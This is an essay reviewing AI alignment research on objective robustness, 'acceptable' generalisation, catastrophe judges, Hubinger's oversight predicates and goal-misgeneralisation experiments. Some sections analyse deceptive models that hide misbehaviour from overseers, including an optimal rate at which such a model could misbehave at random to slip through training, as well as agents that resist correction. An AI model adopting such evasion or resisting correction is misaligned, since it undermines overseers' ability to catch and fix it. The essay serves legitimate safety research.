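Any preference among these functions has to come from outside the data. A learner also cannot get this preference purely from experience with earlier tasks, because learning which biases work is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

However, the proof treats every function as an equally good candidate, and real learning systems do better than chance. The CoinRun agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level also went for coins elsewhere, where it had never earned a reward. So an agent can meet Hubinger's definition without training on every kind of situation, if its biases happen to favour the right way of generalising from what it has seen.

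Ebtekar and colleagues argue for a bias towards short programs that can draw on information already available to the learner. This bias has strong mathematical support for predicting data, but a short program isn't necessarily the one people want. "Keep moving right" may well be shorter than "get the coin", so a designer who wants a bias towards coins has to know that coins are what matter and find a way to build that in.

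Shah preferred this response over Demski's second one, whose central assumption he doubted. He also thought the agent only has to get things right in the situations that actually happen, which are far fewer than all possible ones. He added that it may only need to work for a limited number of steps before its developers retrain it, which limits how far the world can drift.

### Information from inside the agent

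Demski also suggested using inner alignment techniques. If researchers learned how to find and shape an agent's mesa-objective, they could make it refer to coins rather than walls, even though both had earned the same reward. The researchers would supply the missing information, since they know which of the two they meant.

This would be an answer for an agent that has such an objective. Demski was reluctant to rely on it because it requires assuming mesa-objectives, and the appeal of this route was that it could do without them. Shah objected more directly that he didn't expect mesa-objectives "to exist in the relevant sense". His view may have changed. In the comments on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, one reader was surprised by his objection, having just read a two-year-old comment in which Shah seemed to expect mesa-optimisation in advanced AI.

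Koch shared Shah's doubt but still wanted to shape what an agent is trying to do, in some looser sense of "goal". He asked whether developers could do this through the reward, the inductive biases and the training environments. Shah replied that by far the best thing they can do is fine-tune the model with a reward or labelling process that reflects what they actually want. He had taken this for granted and thought he should have said so. On his view, the base objective is still important, but it influences the model only through the data it scores.

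### Demski changes the definition

In the same exchange, Shah named several methods that he thought could help an agent cope with moderate shifts, including adversarial training and having models check one another. None of them formally guarantees that the system will try to do what people want in every situation, and he considered the search for such a guarantee "pretty doomed".

Demski then saw that his definition misrepresented Shah's position. If objective robustness means alignment with the base objective everywhere, it is hard to see how a model that vetoes another model's actions contributes to it, since a veto doesn't change the other model's objective. He proposed that the definition should be something like "generalizes acceptably", which explains how such methods contribute. Shah agreed strongly, and Demski changed the definition in his post to "The behavioral objective generalizes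 acceptably".

He deliberately left "acceptable" open but set two conditions on it. First, people should be happy with a model if they know that it performs well on average on the training data and acceptably in general. Second, acceptable generalisation should be less burdensome than exactly correct generalisation, or there would be little point in settling for it.

The new definition still has the problem of missing information. The CoinRun reward contains no information about whether running past a coin is acceptable, just as it contains none about walls. The advantage of the new definition is that designers need less information and can supply it in ways other than through the base objective's scores.

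The counting argument gives a rough idea of how much less. In the example with 19 inputs, exactly one of the 288 quintillion functions that fit the data is correct at all 16 unseen inputs. Suppose instead that only one of the 19 possible outputs is catastrophic at each unseen input and the rest will do. Then the share of functions that are acceptable everywhere is (18/19)¹⁶, or about 42%. A learner choosing blindly among them would have a fair chance of picking a safe one. But with 1,000 unseen inputs the share falls to about 3 in 10²⁴. "Acceptable" is a lenient standard for any one situation and can still be very demanding across all of them. (The comparison also flatters the new definition somewhat, since Hubinger never required the two objectives to match exactly.)

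### Four agents and a bystander

An invented example shows how the definitions differ. Four agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels are tested on 100 levels. In 90 of these, the coin is at the far end, as in training. In the other ten it is elsewhere. In one of those ten, a person is standing on the path to the end, but the agents can reach the coin without touching the person. The reward is one point per coin, with no penalty for hitting anyone. For now, missing a coin counts as acceptable and hitting a person doesn't.

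Agent A always fetches the coin. Agent B runs to the end and ignores coins and people. Agent C also runs to the end but stops if a person is in the way. Agent D always goes for the coin, but in the level with the person it misjudges a jump, crashes into the person and never gets the coin.

| Agent | Coins | People hit | Objective aligned with the reward? | Objective acceptable? | Behaviour acceptable? |
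|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fetches the coin | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: runs to the end | 90 | 1 | No | No | No |
| C: runs to the end, stops for people | 90 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: seeks the coin, stumbles once | 99 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

All four collect every coin in the 90 ordinary levels, so on-distribution performance doesn't distinguish them. Total reward isn't a much better guide to which ones hit someone. B and C have the same score, although only B hits someone, and D, which also hits someone, beats C by nine coins.

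A and D satisfy Hubinger's definition because both pursue the coin, and the best possible policy for that goal wouldn't crash into anyone here. C doesn't satisfy it, assuming that missing ten coins counts as bad by the standard of the reward. However, A and C behave acceptably and D doesn't, so alignment with the base objective is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptable behaviour.

Whether A passes also depends on the layout. If the coin is directly behind the person, so that the shortest way to it is through them, A will knock them over because it cares only about coins. Its objective is still as closely aligned with the reward as before. Hubinger would sensibly blame the reward and call this a failure of outer alignment. Under the acceptable generalisation definition, A's behaviour is a failure whether or not anyone has asked if the reward was right about people.

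### Does the objective generalise, or the model?

Agent D also shows that the redefinition is ambiguous. In the comments, Demski wrote "generalizes acceptably" without saying what generalises. In the edited post, the behavioural objective does. Koch and Langosco, describing Shah's approach, write that the *model* should generalise acceptably. D passes if the standard applies to its objective, which is harmless in that level, but fails if the standard applies to its behaviour.

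Demski's wording keeps objective robustness distinct from capability robustness, so D's crash can count as a lapse of skill. But it also keeps the behavioural objective, which is hard to infer from an agent that makes mistakes. An observer who assumes that D always does what it wants will conclude that it wanted to hit the person in that level, and then D fails under both wordings. The wordings give different verdicts on D only if the observer can tell a mistake from a preference.

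Demski made a similar point in the comments on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, when Koch complained that mesa-optimisers are too idealised. He replied that anyone who talks about a behavioural objective also assumes that the agent's policy can be summarised as optimising some function. The only difference is whether the agent itself thinks in those terms. If an agent is a jumble of habits, it may have no meaningful behavioural objective, and then there is no clear answer to whether it generalises acceptably.

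If the model itself has to generalise acceptably, these difficulties disappear, because we only need to look at what it does. But objective robustness then becomes the whole of robustness instead of one part of it. An agent that loses its competence when the colours change fails in the same way as one that skilfully pursues the wrong thing, if both do something terrible. B and D get the same verdict, although D needs to jump better and B needs a different goal.

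This might not trouble Shah, who never liked a sharp division between capabilities and objectives, though Koch and Langosco wanted to keep the two apart within his approach, at least as ends of a spectrum. Shah has since drawn a distinction based on knowledge. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system didn't know that its outputs would lead to such harm. By this test, D's crash is a mistake, while the classification of B's behaviour depends on whether B recognises the person and runs on regardless. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the paper's scope, arguing that standard safety engineering such as testing works well when there is no adversary.

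That is a good practical reason to distinguish the kinds of failure, which the wording about the model doesn't do. Their test is difficult too, because it depends on what a system knows. They admit to using "know" very broadly, to include even an instinctive bias the model has learned. But they judge the system by the developer's intent, which still applies in situations the reward doesn't cover.

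### What the weaker conclusion gives up

Demski's two steps no longer fully hold under this definition, because capability robustness and an acceptable objective don't guarantee good performance on the base objective. They guarantee at most that the agent does nothing terrible. Agent C, for example, is skilled and has an acceptable objective, but it ignores the coin in all ten levels where the coin has moved.

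"Performs well" is as loose here as in Hubinger's scheme. D collects 99 coins out of 100, which most people would call performing well on its objective, but it still hits someone. Demski had a similar worry about judging alignment only by the best policy for an objective, since training is unlikely to find that policy.

If the standard applies to the model instead, the first step becomes trivial, because a model that behaves acceptably in all situations does nothing terrible. The step needs no separate premise about capabilities. If we also require good performance in training, we get Shah's two requirements again. This wording states the goal clearly, but it doesn't break the goal into smaller problems, as the chart was meant to do.

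Demski readily accepted the weaker conclusion. He called what Hubinger's route would achieve "strong alignment", in which the system robustly pursues aligned goals, but thought the weaker kind was "very reasonable". This makes sense if nobody knows how to secure strong alignment. However, he told Koch that both routes looked "a bit doomed".

Switching from the stronger definition to acceptable generalisation loses a lot, including usefulness in new situations. One remedy on Shah's slides is a system that detects when it is off distribution and reverts to a safe baseline policy. A CoinRun agent that stood still whenever the coin was out of place would be acceptable under the weaker definition, but it wouldn't get the coin.

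The more serious drawback is that this definition is less useful for prediction. If researchers know that an agent is trying to get the coin, they can roughly predict what it will do in new levels. If they know that it has behaved acceptably in a thousand levels but not why, they can predict much less about the next one. Koch leaned towards Shah's approach, partly because "acceptable" is an easier target than exactly the right goal, but this weakness in prediction left him dissatisfied with a purely behavioural account. A deceptive model looks just like an honest one in training, and he thought that understanding a system's goals by examining its internals was among the best ways to predict how it will generalise.

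Shah's approach allows researchers to study an agent's goals as evidence of what it will do, while still judging it by what it does. He and Hubinger disagree about how much depends on getting the goals right beforehand. According to a summary by the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Shah said in December 2025 that some generalisation risk remains when AI systems become powerful enough to take over, but that he expects people to see problems coming and that work on the underlying difficulties is already possible. Someone who expects such warnings can reasonably settle for acceptable behaviour and keep correcting the system. Hubinger fears a first serious failure that leaves no chance to correct anything, so it matters much more to him that the agent was trying to do the right thing all along.

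## What counts as acceptable, and in which situations

Shah's requirement of "acceptable behavior in all situations" depends on what "acceptable" means and which situations "all" covers. Demski deliberately left "acceptable" open when he changed his definition. But researchers had been proposing meanings for it since 2016, and their proposals differ on whether some fairly ordinary failures are acceptable.

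### No catastrophes

Christiano made the simplest proposal in May 2016. He calls an event a catastrophe if even one occurrence is too many. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian. In his model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which yields a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can show any transcript to a judge, who rules on whether it is catastrophic. They can even submit made-up transcripts before the agent has done anything. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to ask the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as outright failure.

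Under Christiano's proposal, the judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, so that people had a right to expect it to cope. Bad luck and blunders in situations that could never come up don't count. Christiano rates a training method by the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the agent earns if there isn't one. He compares that reward with what the best catastrophe-free policy would earn, which may be less than the best policy overall would earn.

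A yes-or-no ruling is awkward for an agent that can't avoid small risks, such as a car on a public road. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, replaces the ruling with a degree of catastrophic risk, which the learner trades off against reward. The developers choose a risk tolerance, and the lower they set it, the more reward an option must offer to justify the same risk. They therefore have to decide how to weigh catastrophe against reward, which Christiano's ruling doesn't require. The post also assumes that at least one option carries no risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't cover driving, where every option is slightly dangerous.

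### Two conditions on any standard

Christiano also set out two conditions that any definition of acceptability should meet. One is that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The other is that requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. Hubinger (2019) adopted both in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and Demski's two conditions from 2021 are nearly the same.

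These conditions are in tension. If "acceptable" covers everything, any model meets the requirement, including one that earns a high average reward but occasionally kills someone. If it covers only what the designers would ideally want, the requirement is certainly sufficient, but as hard to meet as the original goal. In CoinRun, "never run into a person" seems to be a reasonable middle ground. The conditions don't guarantee that every task has such a standard, and Hubinger seems to accept this. He hopes developers can stay competitive while using advanced machine learning only where there is a clear notion of what is acceptable.

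Hubinger adds that an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. Taken literally, this conflicts with the first of Christiano's conditions. If a chemical plant's controller misreads a gauge and blows up the plant, it has made an honest mistake, but nobody would be happy with it just because its average performance was high. Christiano had narrowed his own focus by 2018, when he wrote that he was mainly interested in malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. He was more hopeful about ruling these out than about ruling out every failure. This division of labour is defensible, and Shah and colleagues later made a similar one when they left mistakes to standard safety engineering. But it means that "acceptable" in Hubinger's sense doesn't imply safe, since mistakes like misreading the gauge still have to be dealt with.

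Demski briefly suggested another meaning, "not actively pursuing a misaligned goal". He was thinking of researchers who would be content with a system that has no inner optimiser, and he couldn't find a good place for this idea on his chart. By this standard, the agent that runs past the coin is unacceptable even on levels where it does no harm, while a system that has habits but no goal is acceptable even if it wrecks the plant. The standard is therefore enough only if catastrophes always come from misaligned goals, which is close to the belief Demski saw behind Hubinger's scheme. Applying the standard also requires researchers to find out what the agent's goals are, which Shah's approach was supposed to avoid.

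### A property of the model

In 2019 Hubinger listed some properties people might want from acceptability, including corrigibility, non-deception and myopia. A corrigible model lets people correct or modify it. A non-deceptive model doesn't try to mislead the people overseeing it. A myopic model optimises only for its current output, so it has no incentive to behave well now for a later gain.

All of these describe the model itself. *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that an overseer would have to test every input to verify a behavioural property, but might be able to verify a property of how the model works by looking inside it. Hubinger therefore added two conditions to Christiano's. It must be fairly easy for an overseer with help from AI systems to check the property, and for training to find a model that has it. He wanted the property that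 is easiest to train and verify among those that make every high-performing model safe.

The proposed definitions of acceptable behaviour all have problems. Christiano proposed a form of corrigibility in which the agent respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to modify it. He argued that such an agent would also make itself more corrigible, since people would want that. Hubinger found it unclear how an overseer could verify that an agent was corrigible in this sense. Wei Dai, a commenter, doubted that this corrigibility would be enough even if verified. People may fail to recognise something as a valuable resource, or an argument may change their minds without their realising that they have lost control. An agent that follows their short-term preferences would then act on these mistakes.

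Disagreement over myopia was sharper. Demski pointed out that a system with a time horizon of one second would use up all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half second. Shortening the horizon helps only if someone knows how short it needs to be. Another commenter thought it would be better to penalise a model for becoming more able to achieve its objective, and expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would.

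Hubinger replied that whether myopia makes a model less useful depends on what the model is learning to do. Suppose developers train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. A model that looks ahead might output blank text, because a person with less to work with is easier to predict later. A myopic model would imitate the person as well as it could, and would be more useful as a result. This answers the objection about usefulness only in that setting, and leaves open Demski's objection that a myopic model might not be safe.

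### Six conditions for a good predicate

Hubinger developed this idea more formally around 2020, in a research agenda that he later halted. (His views have changed since.) He uses three predicates, or yes-or-no properties, of a model M:

- S(M): the model is safe, in the weak sense that it isn't catastrophic.
- A(M): the model is acceptable, meaning that it has whatever property the developers have chosen, such as myopia.
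- O(M): the overseer thinks that the model is acceptable. The overseer might be a team of engineers with tools for inspecting networks.

He then sets six conditions for choosing A well:

1. Basic acceptability: every acceptable model is safe.
2. Basic oversight: if a model is safe and the overseer thinks it acceptable, it really is acceptable.
3. Buffer: a single training step can't turn a safe, acceptable and approved model into a catastrophic one.
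4. Oversight gradient: if a model is safe but the overseer doesn't approve it, each training step moves it away from catastrophe.
5. Performance competitiveness: the best model that is safe, acceptable and approved performs nearly as well as the best safe model of any kind.
6. Training competitiveness: checking for acceptability doesn't make training much harder.

Three yes-or-no properties allow eight combinations, and the first two conditions rule out three of them. The other five are the kinds of model that training might pass through.

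| Hubinger's name | Safe? | Acceptable? | Does the overseer approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer-disallowed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acceptability-disallowed | Yes | No | No |
| Detectable catastrophic | No | No | No |
| Undetectable catastrophic | No | No | Yes |

The basic oversight condition applies only to safe models, because Hubinger wants training never to produce a deceptive model, rather than to depend on an overseer that no deceptive model could fool. Suppose the developers choose myopia as the property that rules out deception, and a model begins to care about what happens after its current output. It isn't deceiving anybody yet, but it is no longer myopic. If the overseer notices at that point, training can still make it myopic again.

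Hubinger gives several reasons against the seemingly simpler approach of looking for deception directly and training it away. The most important is that training pushes a model towards whatever wins the overseer's approval, so a model that hides its deception badly may learn to hide it well. The problem would then appear to have gone away. Early successes could also mislead developers, because a weak model that turns deceptive is easy to catch, while a stronger one may be good at hiding from the start. For this reason, he counts even detectable catastrophic models as part of the danger zone.

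The six conditions also depend on the model being safe when training starts. Hubinger leaves this off his list because it has nothing to do with the choice of property. He thinks a randomly initialised network is very likely to be safe, but is less sure about a large pretrained model that a developer tries to make safe afterwards.

The buffer condition conflicts with performance competitiveness. The buffer consists of safe models that the overseer rejects, and it must be wide enough that training can't cross it between checks. In practice, the overseer probably can't check after every step, so the buffer would have to be many steps wide. But developers could safely have used any model in the buffer, and the best of them may outperform everything the overseer approves. In the extreme case, where the required property specifies exactly how the model must work, developers could never train a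 model more competent than they knew how to specify, which defeats the purpose of machine learning.

The six conditions refine Christiano's two. Basic acceptability states more precisely when acceptability is enough, and the competitiveness conditions state how much of a burden it may impose. The other three are about completing training without producing a catastrophic model, which a standard for behaviour alone doesn't cover.

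A predicate on models is also stricter than a standard for behaviour. Shah's approach allows any model that does nothing terrible, whatever the reason. Hubinger's overseer would reject many of those models because they lack the chosen property, and would accept losing them in return for a property it can check. Which situations count still matters, even though a model either has the property or doesn't, because condition 1 is that every model with the property is safe, and that is a claim about all the situations these models will meet. Demski uses the example of the one-second planner to attack this claim.

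### Which situations count

No agent can behave acceptably in "all situations" if the phrase is taken literally. Suppose an agent faces two buttons unlike anything in its training. In one possible world, the left button causes an explosion and the right one is harmless. In another, the reverse is true. The agent's training was the same in both worlds, so whichever button it presses, it fails in one of them. It could refuse to press either, but there is also a possible world where refusing causes the explosion. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this: no method of choosing is better than any other when averaged over every possible way the world might be. The counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues has the same basis.

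Shah told Demski that he didn't expect a formal guarantee because he found it hard to define "all situations" in a way that avoids the theorem, although he thought giving more weight to simpler possibilities might work. Koch agreed that one must either assume a probability distribution over the inputs or specify a set of environments that the agent might meet.

Christiano's 2016 model assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter pointed out that this is a strong assumption. Suppose the judge looks only at what the agent observes, and the environment can do anything a computer could simulate. Then for any observation the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter how the agent acts. So the assumption can hold only if there are limits on what the environment can do, or if the judge assesses the agent's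 decisions as well as the outcome.

Christiano requires a catastrophically bad decision, which suggests judging the agent's decisions, so a meteorite hitting the plant wouldn't count as the controller's failure. But the commenter suspected that the judge would then be asking whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause harm. That is a different goal from never letting a catastrophe happen, and it again raises the question of what the agent knew.

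Even when a safe policy exists, there may be no general way to recognise it. In conference slides, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2026) concludes that no general filter can decide whether every agent will be safe in every environment. He instead recommends repeated audits, each small enough to finish in reasonable computing time.

A narrower range includes only the situations that actually occur. Shah preferred this, and Hubinger had similarly defined outer alignment by the inputs a model really receives. As a definition, it avoids the two-button problem because only one of the possible worlds is real. But nobody knows in advance which situations will occur, so developers who want to train for them have to guess which are likely.

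Shah's other suggestion shortens the list further. The agent needs to work only for the next N time steps, after which its developers retrain it. How much this helps depends on the damage it can do in the meantime, which *low stakes alignment* expresses in a formula. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano calls his goal met if the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

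ρk√T.

Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision of about ρk/√T, which becomes negligible over a long enough period. Retraining twice as often halves k and therefore the bound. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound guarantees nothing. Retraining therefore can't replace Shah's acceptability requirement.

### What a clean training record proves

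If a model has behaved acceptably for a long time, developers might hope to infer that it will continue to. Hubinger estimates how much evidence such a record provides in the most favourable case, where the steps are independent and identically distributed, so that situations in use come from the same distribution as those in training and what happens at one step doesn't affect another.

Let p be the unknown probability that the model behaves acceptably at any given step. Before training, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After m training steps, all of them acceptable, Bayes' rule gives p the probability density (m + 1)pᵐ, which favours values close to 1. For a given p, the chance that the next n steps are all acceptable is pⁿ. Averaging over what we now believe about p gives

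∫₀¹ pⁿ(m + 1)pᵐ dp = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1).

The chance of at least one failure in n steps of use is therefore

n/(m + n + 1).

For a million acceptable training steps and 10,000 steps of use, the chance is 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. With a million steps of use, it rises to about 50%. So a perfect record is reassuring only about a period much shorter than the record, but a widely used system may take more steps after training than it took during training.

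The estimate is pessimistic because a uniform prior treats a 50% failure rate as being as plausible as any other, and Hubinger notes that developers can reasonably hope to start from a better position. It is also optimistic, since it assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure in training and, above all, that there is no distribution shift. Objective robustness concerns behaviour under distribution shift, so 1% isn't an upper limit for an agent in unfamiliar situations.

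Hubinger also considers a deceptive model that can't distinguish training from use and misbehaves at random, which succeeds if its first lapse comes in use. If a lapse during training gets the model caught, its best strategy is to choose p so that pⁿ = m/(m + n). If it gets through training, it misbehaves in use with probability n/(m + n), almost exactly the same as an honest model with a random fault. Deliberate deception therefore makes the estimate hardly any worse, as long as the model can't distinguish the two settings.

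The figures improve a good deal if people can recover from a failure. Suppose it takes two failures to cause a disaster. Hubinger found by numerical experiment that the risk is then roughly the square of the original, and the exact result under the uniform prior agrees:

n(n − 1)/((m + n)(m + n + 1)).

The risk falls from about 1% to about 0.01% in the first example, but only from 50% to 25% in the second. Hubinger mentions continued training during use as a way to increase the number of failures a system can survive, but this doesn't remove the problem, because some actions can't be undone.

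### What the standard leaves out

An agent that does nothing interesting is acceptable in Hubinger's sense, so acceptability alone doesn't make an agent useful. Shah and Christiano both address this by separately requiring good performance. Christiano's requirement is more ambitious, since he wants the agent, wherever it is used, to do about as well as the best policy that avoids catastrophe. Doing nothing interesting can also be dangerous. For example, a car that stops in the fast lane because it doesn't recognise the road ahead may kill someone.

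Harm can also build up from acts that are individually tolerable. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of small steps. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people didn't understand what the systems were doing. A judge who read the transcripts one at a time might pass all of them. Longer transcripts would help only if the judge could follow years of activity.

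Christiano replies by splitting the alignment problem into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses the same division. On this view, the average-performance requirement, rather than acceptability, is meant to prevent gradual harm. But if the reward doesn't measure gradual harm, the agent can perform strongly by the reward and acceptably at every step while things slowly get worse. Shah's approach therefore still depends heavily on the base objective.

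The judge is another weak point. Christiano thought a human judge would be good enough for weak systems, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. He therefore wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training and understands what that system is doing. Developers could build up to this by using each trained system to help judge the next. One commenter argued that training guarantees only that each system performs well on average, so the helpers might miss some obscure kind of bad behaviour and pass it on. Hubinger's basic oversight condition requires less of the judge, but only because his other conditions are supposed to ensure that the judge never faces a model that can deceive it.

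An acceptable agent might also resist later correction. Neither "does nothing catastrophic" nor Demski's "generalizes acceptably" explicitly requires an agent to let people switch it off or retrain it. This omission is especially serious for Shah's approach, because an agent that has to work for only N steps must allow retraining after those steps. One could reply that resisting correction is itself unacceptable. A commenter on Hubinger's 2019 proposal made a similar suggestion, that behaviour should count as acceptable only if it responds in the right way to continuing feedback. The commenter reasoned that people today can't be expected to make all the value judgements in advance for a future they don't understand.

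Corrigibility alone might be enough if stronger guarantees prove too difficult or too expensive. Another commenter argued, in response to Christiano, that even a corrigible agent of low capability would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. That seems too optimistic for the gauge-reading controller, which could be willing to accept correction and still blow up the plant before anyone could correct it.

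In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi mathematically defines corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. He uses the off-switch game, where a machine can carry out its plan or leave a person free to switch it off. His agent has five scores, for deference to the person, keeping the switch available, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. He proves that such an agent is corrigible, even over several steps and when it sees only part of its environment. But real agents make errors in learning and planning, and he notes in his slides that whether the resulting probability of failure is acceptable depends on where the agent is used.

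### Judging acceptability in practice

Developers have to make that decision before they release a system, and *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a procedure for it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developers first list the outcomes they consider unacceptable. They then divide the system into parts and argue that each part has an acceptably low probability of causing one of those outcomes largely on its own. Finally, they look for ways the parts could cause such an outcome together. They can also assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate of risk.

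Unlike "acceptable behavior in all situations", this standard allows some probability of disaster, as any achievable standard probably must, and it applies only to a stated use, which limits the range of situations. The last step also catches some harms that a judge examining each part separately would miss.

Developers could also require an agent to stay within the scope that people have authorised. Scope is easier to check than most of the properties researchers have proposed, because a tester can compare what an agent did with what it was allowed to do, without working out its goals. This standard is stricter than Christiano's in one respect, since an agent can exceed its permission without causing a catastrophe, but weaker in another, since a controller can destroy a plant using only the valves its operators told it to use.

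## How experiments on goal misgeneralisation define failure

To decide which runs count as failures, researchers studying goal misgeneralisation have to compare the agent's behaviour with a standard, such as the base objective, the designers' intention, or a threshold for harm. The best-known definitions use the base objective or the designers' intention, and some equate the two. This limits how much we can learn from these experiments about Shah's standard of acceptable behaviour.

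### Low reward from a goal-directed agent

Langosco and colleagues begin with a reward function R, which gives a number for each step an agent takes. They train the agent to maximise R and then place it in a changed environment. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent still acts capably there but earns little reward under R because it appears to optimise a different reward, R′.

They call R the "intended objective", although it is also the reward the agent trained on. This causes no problem in a game where the experimenters write the reward themselves. If the two differed, the training reward would determine whether the agent had failed. They explain in a footnote that a model with a badly specified reward behaves in unintended ways but still scores highly on that reward, while a model that misgeneralises its goal scores poorly. The definition therefore measures behaviour against the base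 objective.

Low reward isn't enough to show that an agent's goal has misgeneralised, because an agent that has broken down also earns little. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers borrowed a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. The system can be described as a device that turns inputs into outputs by a rule, or as an agent that optimises a goal. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path better than a wish to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. For the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the rule would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win" is short and useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions are about equally simple.

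Let τ be a trajectory, a record of what a system observed and did. The method asks how probable τ would be if the system were an agent, averaged over possible reward functions R, and how probable it would be if the system were a device, averaged over possible rules d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each reward or rule before seeing any behaviour. If agent and device start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

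P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. The same calculation shows which goals best explain the policy's behaviour.

They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. A device chose each move based on its previous move and the kind of square in front of it. In the results below, a lower negative log-probability means a better explanation.

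| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method picks out the wandering trajectory, but it gives the same value of 0.9999 to the trajectory that goes to the wrong place and the one that always finds the goal. Only the reward distinguishes those two. The researchers scripted these trajectories instead of taking them from trained networks, and they included the true goal among the candidates. The test shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not that anyone could apply it to a real system. Langosco and colleagues admit that choosing sensible weights for the possible goals is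 hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments. For their trained agents, they proposed a plausible goal and described how well the behaviour fitted it.

### Corners, colours and keys

Besides CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on three other games. In the first, a mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

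They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, and enlarged that region in steps. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers. It was still following the proxy "go to the corner" when that proxy no longer fully matched the reward, even in training.

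Another maze had a yellow diagonal line as the target. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between shape and colour. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach it.

Whether this was a failure depends on what the designers intended. The agent had earned reward for yellow lines, and the test had none, so the base objective as the agent met it in training doesn't determine which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour goal misgeneralisation if the designers want lines rather than gems, but the same behaviour is correct if they want yellow things.

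In the last game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

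An agent that eventually opens every chest gets the same total reward whether or not it picks up spare keys first. Picking them up first lowers its reward only if later rewards count for less or if it runs out of time. The definition sets no threshold for "low" reward, so an agent that is only slow could count as either failing or succeeding, while one that chases the pictures and leaves chests unopened clearly fails.

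### A model that could have done the intended task

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, extends the idea to any learning system. Training chooses a function f using a scoring function s(f, D), which measures how well f performs on a dataset D. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if three things are true of the model in the test setting:

- It has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, which s specifies.
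- Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. The model is capable of a task if someone could tune it to perform the task well quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch, for example by using a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. Shah and colleagues call this definition of capability provisional. It adds a condition to Langosco and colleagues' definition, under which an agent could misgeneralise its goal without ever having had the skills for the intended one.

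In the paper's toy example, Alice's assistant learns to book flights by scoring each one by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Her real weights are (−1, −5, −3). Twice she picks a non-stop night flight that isn't the cheapest, because the alternatives have a stop. The weights (1, −5, 2) fit both choices equally well, and an assistant that learns them will look for expensive night flights. It is still capable of booking what Alice wants, because just changing its weights would correct it, but it can't choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights because it has no way to represent that.

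In Monster Gridworld, one of the paper's experiments, the distribution shift came only from testing the agent for longer than it had trained. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps, trained agents had often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields anyway and ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did almost as well as the 200-step one.

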